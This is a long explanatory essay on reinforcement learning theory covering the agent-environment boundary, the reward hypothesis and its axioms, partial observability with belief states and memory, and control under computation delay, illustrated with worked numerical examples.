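Harutyunyan's essay also bears on an example Abel and colleagues take from Niels Bohr, of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of what the person acts and observes with when they use it to feel their way along the wall of a dark room, but it is the object they are examining when they check it for cracks. Abel and colleagues credit Harutyunyan with the point that one could plausibly draw the boundary with the stick inside or outside.

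Learning to drive similarly changes what the driver can treat as an action. On a first lesson, getting into second gear is an outcome the learner tries for and then observes, but a year later it is simply something the driver does. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift this way as an agent's control and understanding grow, and uses the shifting boundary to define what it means to build knowledge.

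The textbook rule does not allow for degrees of control. A driver who misses one gear change in a thousand still lacks absolute control of the gearbox, so under the rule the boundary never moves. Allowing it to move requires a threshold, and the theory provides no basis for deciding whether 95% reliability is enough. A defender of the fixed boundary could reply that the driver's actions are still the same small movements, and that "change gear" is a convenient name for a practised sequence of them. This describes the behaviour equally well, but it gives up the idea that the skilled driver has become a larger agent, which was the attraction of Gupta's proposal.

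An agent's memory can also lie outside its boundary. A driver who sticks directions to the dashboard has less to remember. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, 2026) argues that an environment can function as an agent's memory.

### Choosing the task first

Sutton and Barto have an answer to the charge of circularity. They say the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and that in practice we determine it by choosing the states, actions and rewards, which identifies a particular decision-making task. On this view there is nothing wrong with choosing the actions first. This answer is enough for someone building a learning program, because the program has a task before anyone asks where the agent ends.

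Drawing the boundary at the limit of control is less satisfactory as a definition. Suppose two engineers disagree about a self-driving car. One claims that the software controls the steering angle, and the other that it controls only the command to the steering motor. They can settle this on a test track by sending the same command a thousand times and measuring the wheels' angle. If the angle varies, the first engineer was wrong. But if one counts pedal commands as the actions and the other counts destinations, no measurement can show that either is mistaken, because both can describe the same trip correctly.

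The control rule therefore defines the agent only within a task, and the choice of task is a convention. Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency itself depends on choices of this kind. The choice still has practical consequences, since an agent that chooses only destinations will never learn to avoid a skid. It also affects how anyone judges the result. A car that earns 0.5 at the fork is doing as well as possible if its blurred camera belongs to the environment, but only half as well as possible if the camera belongs to the agent, so an investigator would have to decide where the camera belongs before judging whether the software had chosen badly.

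## A task that no reward can express: testing the reward hypothesis

In the textbook account, a self-driving car's goal comes from outside the agent as one number per step, wherever the designer draws the agent's boundary. This only works if such numbers can express the goal. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, and Michael Littman presented it in an online lecture in 2017. According to the hypothesis, any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward that the agent receives. The hypothesis is about what rewards can express, so it could be true even if nobody ever wrote down a good reward for driving.

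### A number the agent cannot set

Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent, even when the body computes it, because the reward defines the task. If a hungry animal could choose its own reward, from 0 to 1, along with each action, the reward would no longer define a task. The best policy would always choose 1, for a return of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, whether the animal ate or starved.

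Who controls the reward formula matters more than where the reward is calculated. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) allows for calculation by either the agent or a designer. Under "subjective goals", the agent can work out the reward from its own observations. Under "objective goals", a designer supplies it and may base it on things the agent never observes. Even when the agent calculates the reward, it doesn't choose the formula. A program that can rewrite its own formula raises a different problem, which belongs to the theory of embedded agents.

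### Two doors and a rule about sides

A robot shuttles along a corridor between a north door and a south door. At each door it passes people on the left or on the right, and either way it then goes to the other door. The building's manager doesn't mind which side the robot uses, provided it uses the same side at both doors. If the robot chooses a side based only on which door it is at, there are four possible policies, and two of them are acceptable.

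Let r(N, L) be the reward for keeping left at the north door, and so on. If the robot starts in the north and uses side x there and side y in the south, its return is

$$V(xy) = \frac{r(N,x) + \gamma\, r(S,y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Adding the returns of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four rewards once. So does adding the returns of the two unacceptable ones, which means that

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

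If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand sum would be larger than the right-hand sum. But the sums are always equal, so no choice of the four rewards can express the manager's rule. The table shows one failed attempt and one repair, both with γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Acceptable | Return if each left earns 1 | Return if repeating the last side earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
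| Left at both doors | yes | 10 | 9 |
| Right at both doors | yes | 0 | 9 |
| Left in the north, right in the south | no | 5.26 | 0 |
| Right in the north, left in the south | no | 4.74 | 0 |

The repair is to add the robot's previous action to the state. The reward can then depend on two successive choices together, and the equation no longer holds. Such a reward is impossible when the state contains only the door, because keeping left in the north would earn 1 on some visits and 0 on others, and nothing in the state would distinguish those visits.

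Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the opposite task, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. They prove that changing the discount factor, or how one state leads to another, doesn't make it possible to express this task with a Markov reward. They define a Markov reward as one that depends only on the latest state, action and next state. They consider only such rewards because they are standard in the field and because the number of possible histories grows too fast for learning.

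### What it takes to express a task

The manager could avoid the problem by picking a convention. Rewarding every left makes "left at both doors" the best policy, and that policy is acceptable. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, some reward makes it optimal. They call the problem rather trivial when "express a task" means making a single target policy optimal.

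They also require the reward to rank the other policies correctly, because a learner often fails to find the best one. Suppose a bin blocks the left side of the north door, so the robot must keep right there. The reward for keeping left now gives 4.74 for breaking the manager's rule and 0 for following it. Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis is about whether a reward has to get such comparisons right.

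Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she sends. Alice can state her task in three forms.

- She can list the acceptable policies, like the manager of the corridor.
- She can rank policies, leaving some pairs unranked.
- She can rank trajectories, meaning runs of a fixed length, which covers instructions like "reach the goal within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty."

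For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that some task in some environment has no suitable Markov reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the first result informally as though every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or neither, which covers every possible list.

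Some tasks of Alice's first form can be expressed by a reward unless all acceptable policies must be equally good. Suppose that any policy is acceptable except keeping right at both doors. Rewarding every left gives the three acceptable policies returns of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the bad one 0. But no reward can make the three equally good and the fourth worse, because if switching from left to right at either door alone doesn't change the return, switching at both doesn't either.

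Abel and colleagues also count another kind of failure, in which Alice might care what the agent does in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state have equal returns, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues reject this example because the two policies produce identical histories, and they see no goal that one could serve better than the other. They also object to defining goals by lists of policies, because an agent has little left to compute if its goal already prescribes its behaviour.

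### An algorithm and two experiments

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a reward for Alice's task or shows that none exists. It uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state. For a list of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Compute these weights for every acceptable policy and for its neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state.
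2. Write down the constraints: all acceptable policies have equal returns, and each neighbour's return is lower by at least some margin.
3. Use linear programming to find the rewards that give the largest margin.
4. Return those rewards if the margin is positive. Otherwise report that no reward exists.

Checking the neighbours is enough because any series of one-state improvements from a bad policy to the best one has to pass through one of them. In the corridor, the neighbours are the two mixed policies, and the equation above makes the margin zero.

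The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input can be enormous, since even four states with three actions have 81 policies. This running time also requires that rewards can take infinitely many values. If Alice ranks policies and rewards can take only finitely many values, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

In the first experiment, the researchers drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, typically in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no reward that could express them. Lists whose policies differed more from one another were harder to express, as the corridor example suggests. Random lists poorly represent what people want from machines, so the experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among possible tasks,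 but not how common they are in practice.

The second experiment used a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies that avoid stepping towards the fire. Q-learning quickly found one of them with the reward that the algorithm had designed, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 at the goal and −1 at the fire. This comparison favours the designed reward, because the score measured closeness to the same policies that were used to design that reward.

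Choosing a reward can also require knowing the environment. One reward sometimes works in several environments, and the same algorithm will find it. But Abel and colleagues describe a task that can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments, but not by the same reward in both. The task is to take action a in the first room and action b in the second. In one environment, a means "stay" and b means "leave", so the agent ends up staying in the first room and the reward must favour that room. In the other environment, the actions have the opposite effects, so the reward must favour the second room. Their proof covers rewards that depend only on the room.

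### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues define a goal, independently of any environment, as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. In a given environment, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the histories it produces always rank at least as highly under the goal. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. People violate these axioms in experiments, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's behaviour is separate from the goal they are pursuing.

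**Completeness** requires that, for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* objects that some values may not share a scale. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, it gives happiness and justice as one possible example, and a walk on the beach and a breakfast as another. Chang observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass.

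Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana would take the banana if it came with a euro, but someone torn between two jobs in different cities may remain torn after one employer adds a day of holiday. No reward function can represent this inability to compare, because any two returns are equal or one is higher. The agent still has to act, so the reward sets an exchange rate between the two values, even though the designer never held one. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann worked out a version of utility theory without the completeness axiom, which says that any two options can be compared.

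**Transitivity** means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Bowling and colleagues think that no coherent goal could break this rule, which is plausible for one person, but groups easily break it. Suppose three people compare three chatbot answers. One ranks them 1, 2, 3, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of the group then prefer answer 1 to 2, the same share prefer 2 to 3, and the same share prefer 3 to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses these proportions to show that some pooled preferences can't be represented by any scalar reward. To match them, the reward for answer 1 minus that for 2, 2 minus 3, and 3 minus 1 would all have to be positive, but these differences add up to zero.

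**Independence** means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Goals that limit an average can violate this. For example, a courier company might want as many deliveries as possible but no more than one complaint a day on average. Its careful plan averages 10 deliveries and 1 complaint a day, and its fast plan averages 20 deliveries and 2 complaints. The fast plan exceeds the limit, so the company prefers the careful one. But if there is an even chance each day that a storm cancels all work, the careful plan averages 5 deliveries and half a complaint, and the fast plan averages 10 deliveries and 1 complaint. Both plans are then within the limit, so the company prefers the fast one.

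Bowling and colleagues add that if the storm doesn't come, the fast plan will cause two complaints, so the company should switch back to the careful plan. The right plan for a dry day would therefore depend on a storm that never happened, which they consider much harder to accept than a violation of independence. But a company that averages over a whole year can reply that its storms do happen, on other days.

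**Continuity** requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The courier company's preferences break this axiom too. A lazy plan with 5 deliveries and 1 complaint ranks below the careful plan and above the fast one. Mixing any chance of the fast plan into the careful plan pushes the average over the limit, which makes the mixture worse than the lazy plan. With no chance of the fast plan, only the careful plan remains, and it is better than the lazy plan, so no mixture is exactly as good. Strict priorities such as "safety above all else" break the axiom for the same reason.

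**Temporal γ-indifference.** This is the axiom that Bowling and colleagues add. Let t be one step of experience and let u measure how good a history is. Putting t in front of two possible futures A and B must scale the difference between them by a factor that depends only on t:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, so an earlier step can shrink or erase a preference but can't reverse it. The corridor requires a reversal, because the better side in the south is whichever side was kept in the north. Given the axiom, the preference for left after keeping left implies that left is better in the south considered on its own, and the preference for right after keeping right implies the opposite.

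The first four axioms are enough to guarantee a reward that may depend on the whole history, since the reward for each step can be the amount that step adds to u. Computing such a reward could take unlimited memory. The fifth axiom guarantees that the reward can depend on the latest step alone. Adding the previous action to the state works because it puts the needed part of the history into the latest step. So whether the hypothesis holds in the corridor depends on what the designer puts in the state, and most of what else the hypothesis claims is in the other four axioms.

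### Risk, several objectives and locked doors

Aversion to risk shows how hard it can be to separate these axioms. In an example based on one by Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, with equal odds, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is the average total reward minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives a score of 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward makes the total always 1, for a score of 1. The best choice depends on an earlier reward, so Bowling and colleagues find a violation of the fifth axiom and suggest enlarging the state. *Three Dogmas* instead names independence as the axiom that excludes risk-sensitive goals.

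This score violates both axioms. A certain total of 2 scores higher than a certain total of 1. But if each is replaced by an even chance of that total or 0, the scores become 1 − 3 = −2 and 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the order reverses. If the agent remembers the first payment, a reward can make the cautious policy optimal, but no reward can reproduce the whole ranking. A milder form of caution, maximising the expected square root of the total, respects independence, and a reward can express it if the state includes the running total.

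Skalse and Abate prove a general result for cases where the definition of the state is left unchanged. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. An engineer who prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11 therefore can't get that caution by switching to a reward whose return is the logarithm of the old return, or any other standard risk-averse function of it. The result no longer applies if each state records the entire path that led to it, but Skalse and Abate consider this workaround impractical because building the new reward would take detailed knowledge of the environment.

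They also examine agents with several objectives. A single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose a taxi service judges each policy by the lower of its scores for safety and punctuality. A policy that scores 4 on both then beats policies that score 10 on one and 0 on the other. But adding the scores with equal weights gives the balanced policy 8 and the lopsided ones 10, and with any other positive weights, at least one lopsided policy still beats the balanced one.

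Skalse and Abate's last class contains tasks about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A robot in an unfamiliar building might satisfy every reward for staying out of dangerous rooms and still let a door lock behind it. In any one building, the designer can list the places with no way back and penalise them, so an ordinary reward can express the task. But the list differs between buildings, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such a task in all environments, unless the task never depended on what was possible. They think that needing a separate list for each environment goes against the point of reinforcement learning, which is to specify a task before anyone knows the environment.

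A task that no reward can express may still be learnable. Researchers have built algorithms for strict priorities, limits on averages, risk and some tasks about possibility. These algorithms receive something other than a single reward to add up.

Abel and Ho therefore treat reward as one language for goals among many. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different rewards can have the same meaning if they rank policies identically. In their example, a runner who wants a fast marathon rewards herself for each day's improvement on the day before. With only this reward, her best strategy is to slow down and improve again repeatedly. Adding a matching penalty for slowing down restores the original goal. They list average reward, constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic (formulas about what must happen and when) as more expressive than Markov reward. Markov reward is attractive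 because dynamic programming works on it directly.

### "Reward is enough"

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a bolder claim in *Reward is enough* (2021). As Bowling and colleagues quote it, intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward." The reward hypothesis is about goals, whereas this claim is about abilities such as perception and language. Someone could accept that a reward can express every goal and still doubt that pursuing reward explains how an agent comes to see or speak. The theorem about the five axioms doesn't bear on that doubt, since it describes which preferences a reward can represent, not what a system must be able to do to satisfy them.

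Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). According to Skalse and Abate, Vamplew's group argues that agents with several separate rewards can capture important aspects of intelligence that agents with a single reward can't. The group uses qualitative arguments and evidence from biology, and also considers which approach is a more feasible and safer route to general intelligence. The mathematics partly supports them, because several rewards can express rankings that one can't, but it doesn't follow that intelligence needs those rankings. In 2021, Abel and colleagues had left open the related question of whether a reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

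*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), a more recent response, also draws on biology. It accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues but separates two levels of goal in a bacterium. The terminal goal is to survive long enough to replicate, and instrumental goals, such as moving towards food and keeping acidity within limits, serve that end. The paper argues that the reward hypothesis faces a separate challenge at each level. A reading on acidity could at least resemble a reward, because it arrives continually and the bacterium can respond to it, but it is harder to say what signal would play that role for replication.

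### Whether an agent needs a reward

In both Bowling and colleagues' account and the bare definition from 2023, the interface contains only observations and actions. *Three Dogmas* likewise treats agents that learn from a reward signal as an important special case. But the textbook includes reward in its definition of an agent, and its best argument for this is that nothing else in the interface gives the agent a goal.

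Requiring reward could mean that a system must behave as if it were maximising one. That excludes very little, because any policy that picks one fixed action in each state is optimal under a reward of 1 for taking that action and 0 for taking any other. By this test, even a can-collecting robot that always runs its battery flat counts as a successful agent whose goal is to follow its own policy.

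The requirement could instead be that the system actually receives a reward. This would exclude some systems, but it could also treat two systems that act identically differently. If one corridor robot learns from rewards to keep left and another gets the same rule from an engineer, only the first would count as an agent. Language models that received rewards in training but receive none in use would stop being agents on release. People weighing aims they can't compare would also be doubtful cases, since no reward could represent those aims.

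A definition of agency could require only that the system pursue some preference over histories, even if no numerical reward expresses it. The corridor robot would then qualify as an agent whether or not its state includes its last action. But the definition would also need a way to tell which preference a system has. A robot that goes left at both doors might be following the manager's rule, or it might just prefer the left.

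## A video game with a flickering screen: observation, memory and agent state

The corridor robot's state had to include its previous action before a reward could express the manager's rule. A video game screen can also leave out information the agent needs. In Pong, a simple tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, a single screen shows where the ball is but not whether it is moving toward the agent or away from it. Keeping some of the past solves this problem, but the designer has to decide how much to keep and in what form.

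### Four frames and a blank screen

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN on seven Atari games from the pixels and the changes in score. Because different situations inside the console can produce the same screen, they defined the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions, which makes the game an ordinary, though enormous, MDP. But neural networks have trouble with inputs of arbitrary length, so the researchers gave DQN only the last four frames, in grey and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a set-up in which the agent acts only on every fourth frame, so its input covers 16 frames of the game, or about a quarter of a second. That is enough to show the ball's speed and direction, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches frame stacking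 for this reason.

A stack of four frames is not enough if something that happened five frames ago still matters. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, looked for a game that needs a longer memory among 49 Atari titles, found none, and made one. In flickering Pong, the screen goes blank with probability 0.5 at every step. An agent needs at least two visible frames to see the ball move. A stack of four contains fewer than two on about 31% of steps, and a stack of ten on about 1%.

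They replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM, a layer that carries internal values from one step to the next, and gave this network one frame at a time. They trained it on runs of ten steps, so a DQN given ten stacked frames had the same screens available. In flickering Pong, where the first player to reach 21 points wins, the recurrent network won by 12.1 points on average and DQN lost by 9.9. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the recurrent network beat both the four-frame and the ten-frame DQN.

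Across ten flickering games, the recurrent network was significantly better only in Pong and significantly worse only in Beam Rider, a shooting game. The differences in the other eight were not significant. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence has no systematic advantage over stacking frames, although the recurrent network lost less of its score when they trained it on clear screens and tested it on flickering ones. The scores are now dated, but the two networks reflect different ideas about where an agent's memory belongs, and that question is still open.

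### Keeping odds on a hidden state

If an Atari game is treated as a POMDP, its hidden state is the 128 bytes of memory in the console. An agent that knows how the hidden state changes and how it produces observations can keep a belief state. This assigns a probability to every possible hidden state, given what the agent has observed and done so far.

The standard small example is the tiger problem, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994) and which a software tutorial on R-universe still uses. A tiger waits behind one of two closed doors, with equal probability. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening gives a hint about the tiger's side that is right 85% of the time. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, then a hint of "left" changes it by Bayes' rule to

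$$b' = \frac{0.85\,b}{0.85\,b + 0.15\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose that opening the tiger's door costs 100, opening the other door earns 10 and listening costs 1.

| Hints so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Average result of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| left, right | 0.5 | −45 |

Opening a door is worthwhile after two agreeing hints, but not after one. The belief depends only on how many more hints have pointed left than right. After 20 hints there are over a million possible histories, but only 21 possible beliefs. Nothing else in the history would improve any prediction, so the agent loses nothing by acting on the belief alone. In some problems an agent can remember even less. Kaelbling and colleagues show how to extract a controller with a finite memory from some POMDP solutions. In the tiger problem,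 an agent that opens a door as soon as one side has two more hints than the other only has to remember the current difference.

This approach requires a complete and correct model. If the hints are right only 60% of the time, two agreeing hints justify a probability of 0.69, but the agent will compute 0.97 and open a door at an average loss of about 24. Belief states can also be enormous. The console's 128 bytes have $2^{1024}$ possible settings, and a full belief state needs a probability for each, although real games reach only a tiny fraction of them. Exact planning is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that the approach has many significant applications but don't recommend it as a route to artificial intelligence.

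### Doing without a hidden state

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the hidden state and describes the environment only by its observation probabilities, as the bare definition does. Earlier work by Andrew McCallum and by Marcus Hutter took a similar form. Hutter used histories to define an ideal agent called AIXI.

Omitting the hidden state doesn't reduce the range of environments, because anyone who wants a hidden state can treat the history itself as one. In practice, a POMDP adds the assumption that the hidden state is small enough to reason about. Without that assumption, the agent has to deal with a history that grows at every step and never repeats, so an agent that kept a separate value estimate for each history would never use the same estimate twice.

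Predictive state representations offer a way to shorten the history without reintroducing anything unseen. Michael Littman, Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed them in 2001. The agent keeps the probabilities of a few chosen tests, where a test is a sequence of future actions and observations, such as "listen and hear left". In the tiger problem, one test is enough. Let q be the probability that the next hint will be "left". Then q = 0.15 + 0.7b, so q contains the same information as the belief, and the agent can update it directly:

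$$q' = 1 - \frac{0.1275}{q} \ \text{ after "left"}, \qquad q' = \frac{0.1275}{1-q} \ \text{ after "right"}$$

The prediction starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.745 after one hint of "left" and 0.829 after a second. Neither formula refers to a tiger, so someone with only a record of past hints could estimate the constant 0.1275 by counting how often a second "left" follows a first. Sutton and Barto consider this the main attraction, since predictions about observable events should be easier to learn than beliefs about a state nobody observes. The agent still needs to find a suitable set of tests, which is harder when it doesn't know in advance which tests will work.

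They define a summary of the history as Markov if any two histories with the same summary give the same probabilities for the next observation. They conclude that such a summary is also enough to predict any longer sequence and to act optimally, but this needs one more condition. For example, an environment might show the result of a coin toss, then two blank screens, then the result again. A summary could omit the result at the first blank screen and include it again at the second. It would predict every next observation correctly, but at the first blank screen it couldn't predict two steps ahead. The conclusion holds if the agent must compute each summary from the previous one, because it then can't recover information it has dropped.

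### A summary updated at every step

An agent that computes its summaries this way needs an update function:

$$S_{t+1} = u(S_t, A_t, O_{t+1})$$

Sutton and Barto make u a central part of any agent that can't observe everything. The belief, the hint forecast, DQN's frame stack and the LSTM all fit this form. The frame stack adds the newest frame and discards the oldest, while the LSTM's update is learned in training. The function doesn't have to preserve everything that matters, but Sutton and Barto warn that small errors in one-step predictions can build up and make long-term predictions much worse. In 2018 they knew of no useful theoretical guarantees for such approximate states.

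In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) proved a guarantee about the reward that the agent earns, rather than the accuracy of its predictions. They measure how much the agent state leaves out by its distortion. This is the largest difference, over all agent states and actions, between the best returns achievable after taking the same action in two histories that lead to the same agent state. Their agent uses a form of Q-learning that starts with high estimates and lowers them with experience. Its average reward eventually falls short of the best possible by at most four times the distortion. The distortion here covers every planning horizon at least as long as the time needed to judge the best policy available to the agent. In some environments, no policy based on the agent state can bring the shortfall below the distortion itself. The learning time grows with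 the number of agent states but doesn't depend on the number of environment states.

One of their simulations shows how little an agent may need to store. A service station earns $1 from each arriving customer. Slow service is free, while fast service costs 50 cents per step, and long waits drive away later customers. The number of arrivals depends on the longest wait among the last dozen customers, but the agent's state records only whether a customer is present. The best policy is to serve everyone fast, which requires no memory of past waits. Two simpler learners never moved beyond slow service, because a small increase in speed didn't seem worth its cost. The optimistic learner eventually did better than always serving slowly.

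The tiger problem shows how loose the guarantee can be. Suppose the agent stores the lead of one side over the other, up to a maximum of two, and opens a door when the lead reaches two. If every opening starts a new round, this policy earns the highest possible average reward per step. But the distortion includes histories that the policy never produces. After a hundred hints of "left" and then two of "right", the stored lead is zero, although the tiger is almost certainly on the left. A hundred hints of "right" followed by two of "left" also give zero. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, as the theorem requires, the distortion is therefore at least about 1. The theorem then allows an average loss of 4, but the largest possible loss is 1, so the bound is uninformative even though the agent's memory is good enough for optimal play.

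The theorem also assumes a fixed update function and a table with an entry for every pair of state and action. A frame stack has a fixed update, but there are far too many possible stacks for a table. The update isn't fixed in an LSTM or in MuZero, whose recurrent network changes with experience. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### An agent with an inside

In the textbook's basic account, the environment gives the agent its state. In all these later versions, the environment provides only observations, and the agent constructs its state from them. Two agents that receive the same screens can therefore be in different states if one has stored the ball's direction and the other hasn't.

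Lu and colleagues divide an agent's state into three parts. The aleatoric state describes the agent's current situation, the epistemic state holds what it has learned about the environment, and the algorithmic state covers the rest, such as an internal clock or random numbers. For DQN, the aleatoric state is the recent frames, and the epistemic state includes the network's weights and the stored past experience. The aleatoric state changes when the ball bounces, while the epistemic state changes when the agent learns that a particular bounce usually leads to a lost point.

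The bare definition doesn't include any of these parts, because it counts agents that behave identically as the same agent. In the tiger problem, one agent could store the belief b, another the forecast q and a third the lead, and all three could open the same door at the same moment, so an outside observer couldn't tell which of them represented a tiger.

But behaviour does set a minimum on an agent's memory. If two histories lead an agent to respond differently to the same future hints, it has to store something different after each. An agent that opens a door once either side leads by two must distinguish leads of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so it needs at least five internal states if its action depends on the state alone. This count assumes the hints leave no trace. If someone chalked each hint on the wall, the agent could read the marks before every choice and wouldn't need any memory of its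 own.

### Whether memory has to be inside

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* makes this idea precise. Martin and his co-authors define an artifact as an observation that guarantees a particular, different observation came earlier. For example, a reader who sees a folded page can infer that she once saw it unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without becoming less informative about the next observation, because the artifact already determines the earlier one.

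The formal version requires the artifact to determine both that the earlier observation happened and when. Footprints in snow usually wouldn't qualify. A digital clock would qualify for an agent that checks it every minute, because a reading of 12:05 guarantees that the agent saw 12:04 a minute earlier. But few people would call the clock a memory of having seen 12:04. The theorem identifies redundancy in a history, which is a broader category than memory.

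The experiments measure how many weights a learner needs. The learner moves around a 13-by-13 grid and earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches a hidden goal, after which it returns to the start. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. In some runs, the learner can also see the shortest path drawn on the floor. In others, its own movements leave a trail that gradually fades. It acts only on what it currently sees. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs.

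| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path drawn | Learner's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

A learner with 16 weights per action and a visible path earns more than three times as much as one with 64 weights and no visible path. Martin and his co-authors say that the first learner has externalised memory, meaning that it would need more internal capacity to do as well without the path. However, the number of weights also determines how much the learner can see, since 16 weights cover a 4-by-4 patch of pixels and 64 cover a whole cell. A second set of experiments separates capacity from field of view by showing neural networks of every size the same image. In these, a two-layer network earned 4,191 with the path visible, and a three-layer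 network of the same width earned 3,658 without it.

These results support the claim about capacity better than the claim about memory. The experimenters drew the shortest path before the learner had moved, so the path guides the learner but doesn't record what it did. Even geometric landmarks helped. With landmarks and 256 weights, the learner earned 7,657, compared with 6,434 with 400 weights and no landmarks. But this comparison is weak, because the learner had already earned 6,842 with 256 weights and no landmarks. The paper's response is that reading may matter more than writing when an agent is learning to navigate.

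The fading trail is the only case in which the learner writes the record it later reads, and nobody programmed it to do so deliberately. With 256 weights, the learner with the trail earned significantly more reward than the 400-weight learner without one. With 16 weights, where the drawn path made the biggest difference, the trail hardly helped. So the evidence for memory in the ordinary sense comes from the trail, the weaker of the two effects.

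Martin and his co-authors conclude that a memory process can cut across the agent's boundary. Under the control rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, however, the boundary hasn't moved. The learner can't change the trail at will, since the trail fades at its own rate, and the trail affects the learner's choices only by appearing in its observations. A function from histories to actions still describes the agent correctly, but the amount of history it has to store changes. One can also draw the boundary around the learner and its trail together, which makes the trail part of a larger agent's state instead of an observation. As with the different boundaries for a car, no experiment can determine which description is right.

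The same choice applies to DQN. Fixed code stacks the four frames, and the network can't alter it. Martin and his co-authors assign a fixed camera to the environment because the designer chose it. By that standard, the frame stack also belongs to the environment, and the DQN network has no memory of where the ball was. The LSTM's memory is inside the agent, because training shapes what it keeps. The scores of the two arrangements don't differ significantly in eight of the ten flickering games.

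## A robot that moves while its controller computes: the assumption of turns

When DQN plays Pong in a simulator, the game pauses until the network has chosen a move, and the network then sits idle until the next screen arrives. The function p depends on this arrangement because it gives the next state based on the state the agent saw, as if nothing had changed while the agent was choosing. *Thinking While Moving* (2020), a paper on robots that grasp objects, describes the usual agent as one that observes a state and "freezes time while computing an action".

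The assumption of turns does no harm in chess. But suppose a robot arm accepts a command every 20 milliseconds and its policy takes 200 milliseconds to compute one. Each command is then based on a state that is ten steps old. If the arm's hand is moving at half a metre per second, it will have moved 10 centimetres by the time the command arrives.

### Ten steps late

The one-variable plant from the pole-balancing case shows how a delay can affect control. A command u changes the distance from the target from x to x + u, and each step adds a penalty of x² + u². Without a delay, the best control is u = −0.618x. The table starts from x = 10, with the motor idle until the first command is ready. In the last two rows, the controller starts a new calculation whenever it finishes one.

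| Computing time | Rule | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.618x | 161.8 |
| one step | −0.618 × (x + the command now running) | 261.8 |
| one step | −0.618x | 361.8 |
| ten steps | −0.618x, motor idle between commands | about 1,818 |
| ten steps | −0.618x, motor repeats the last command | grows without limit |

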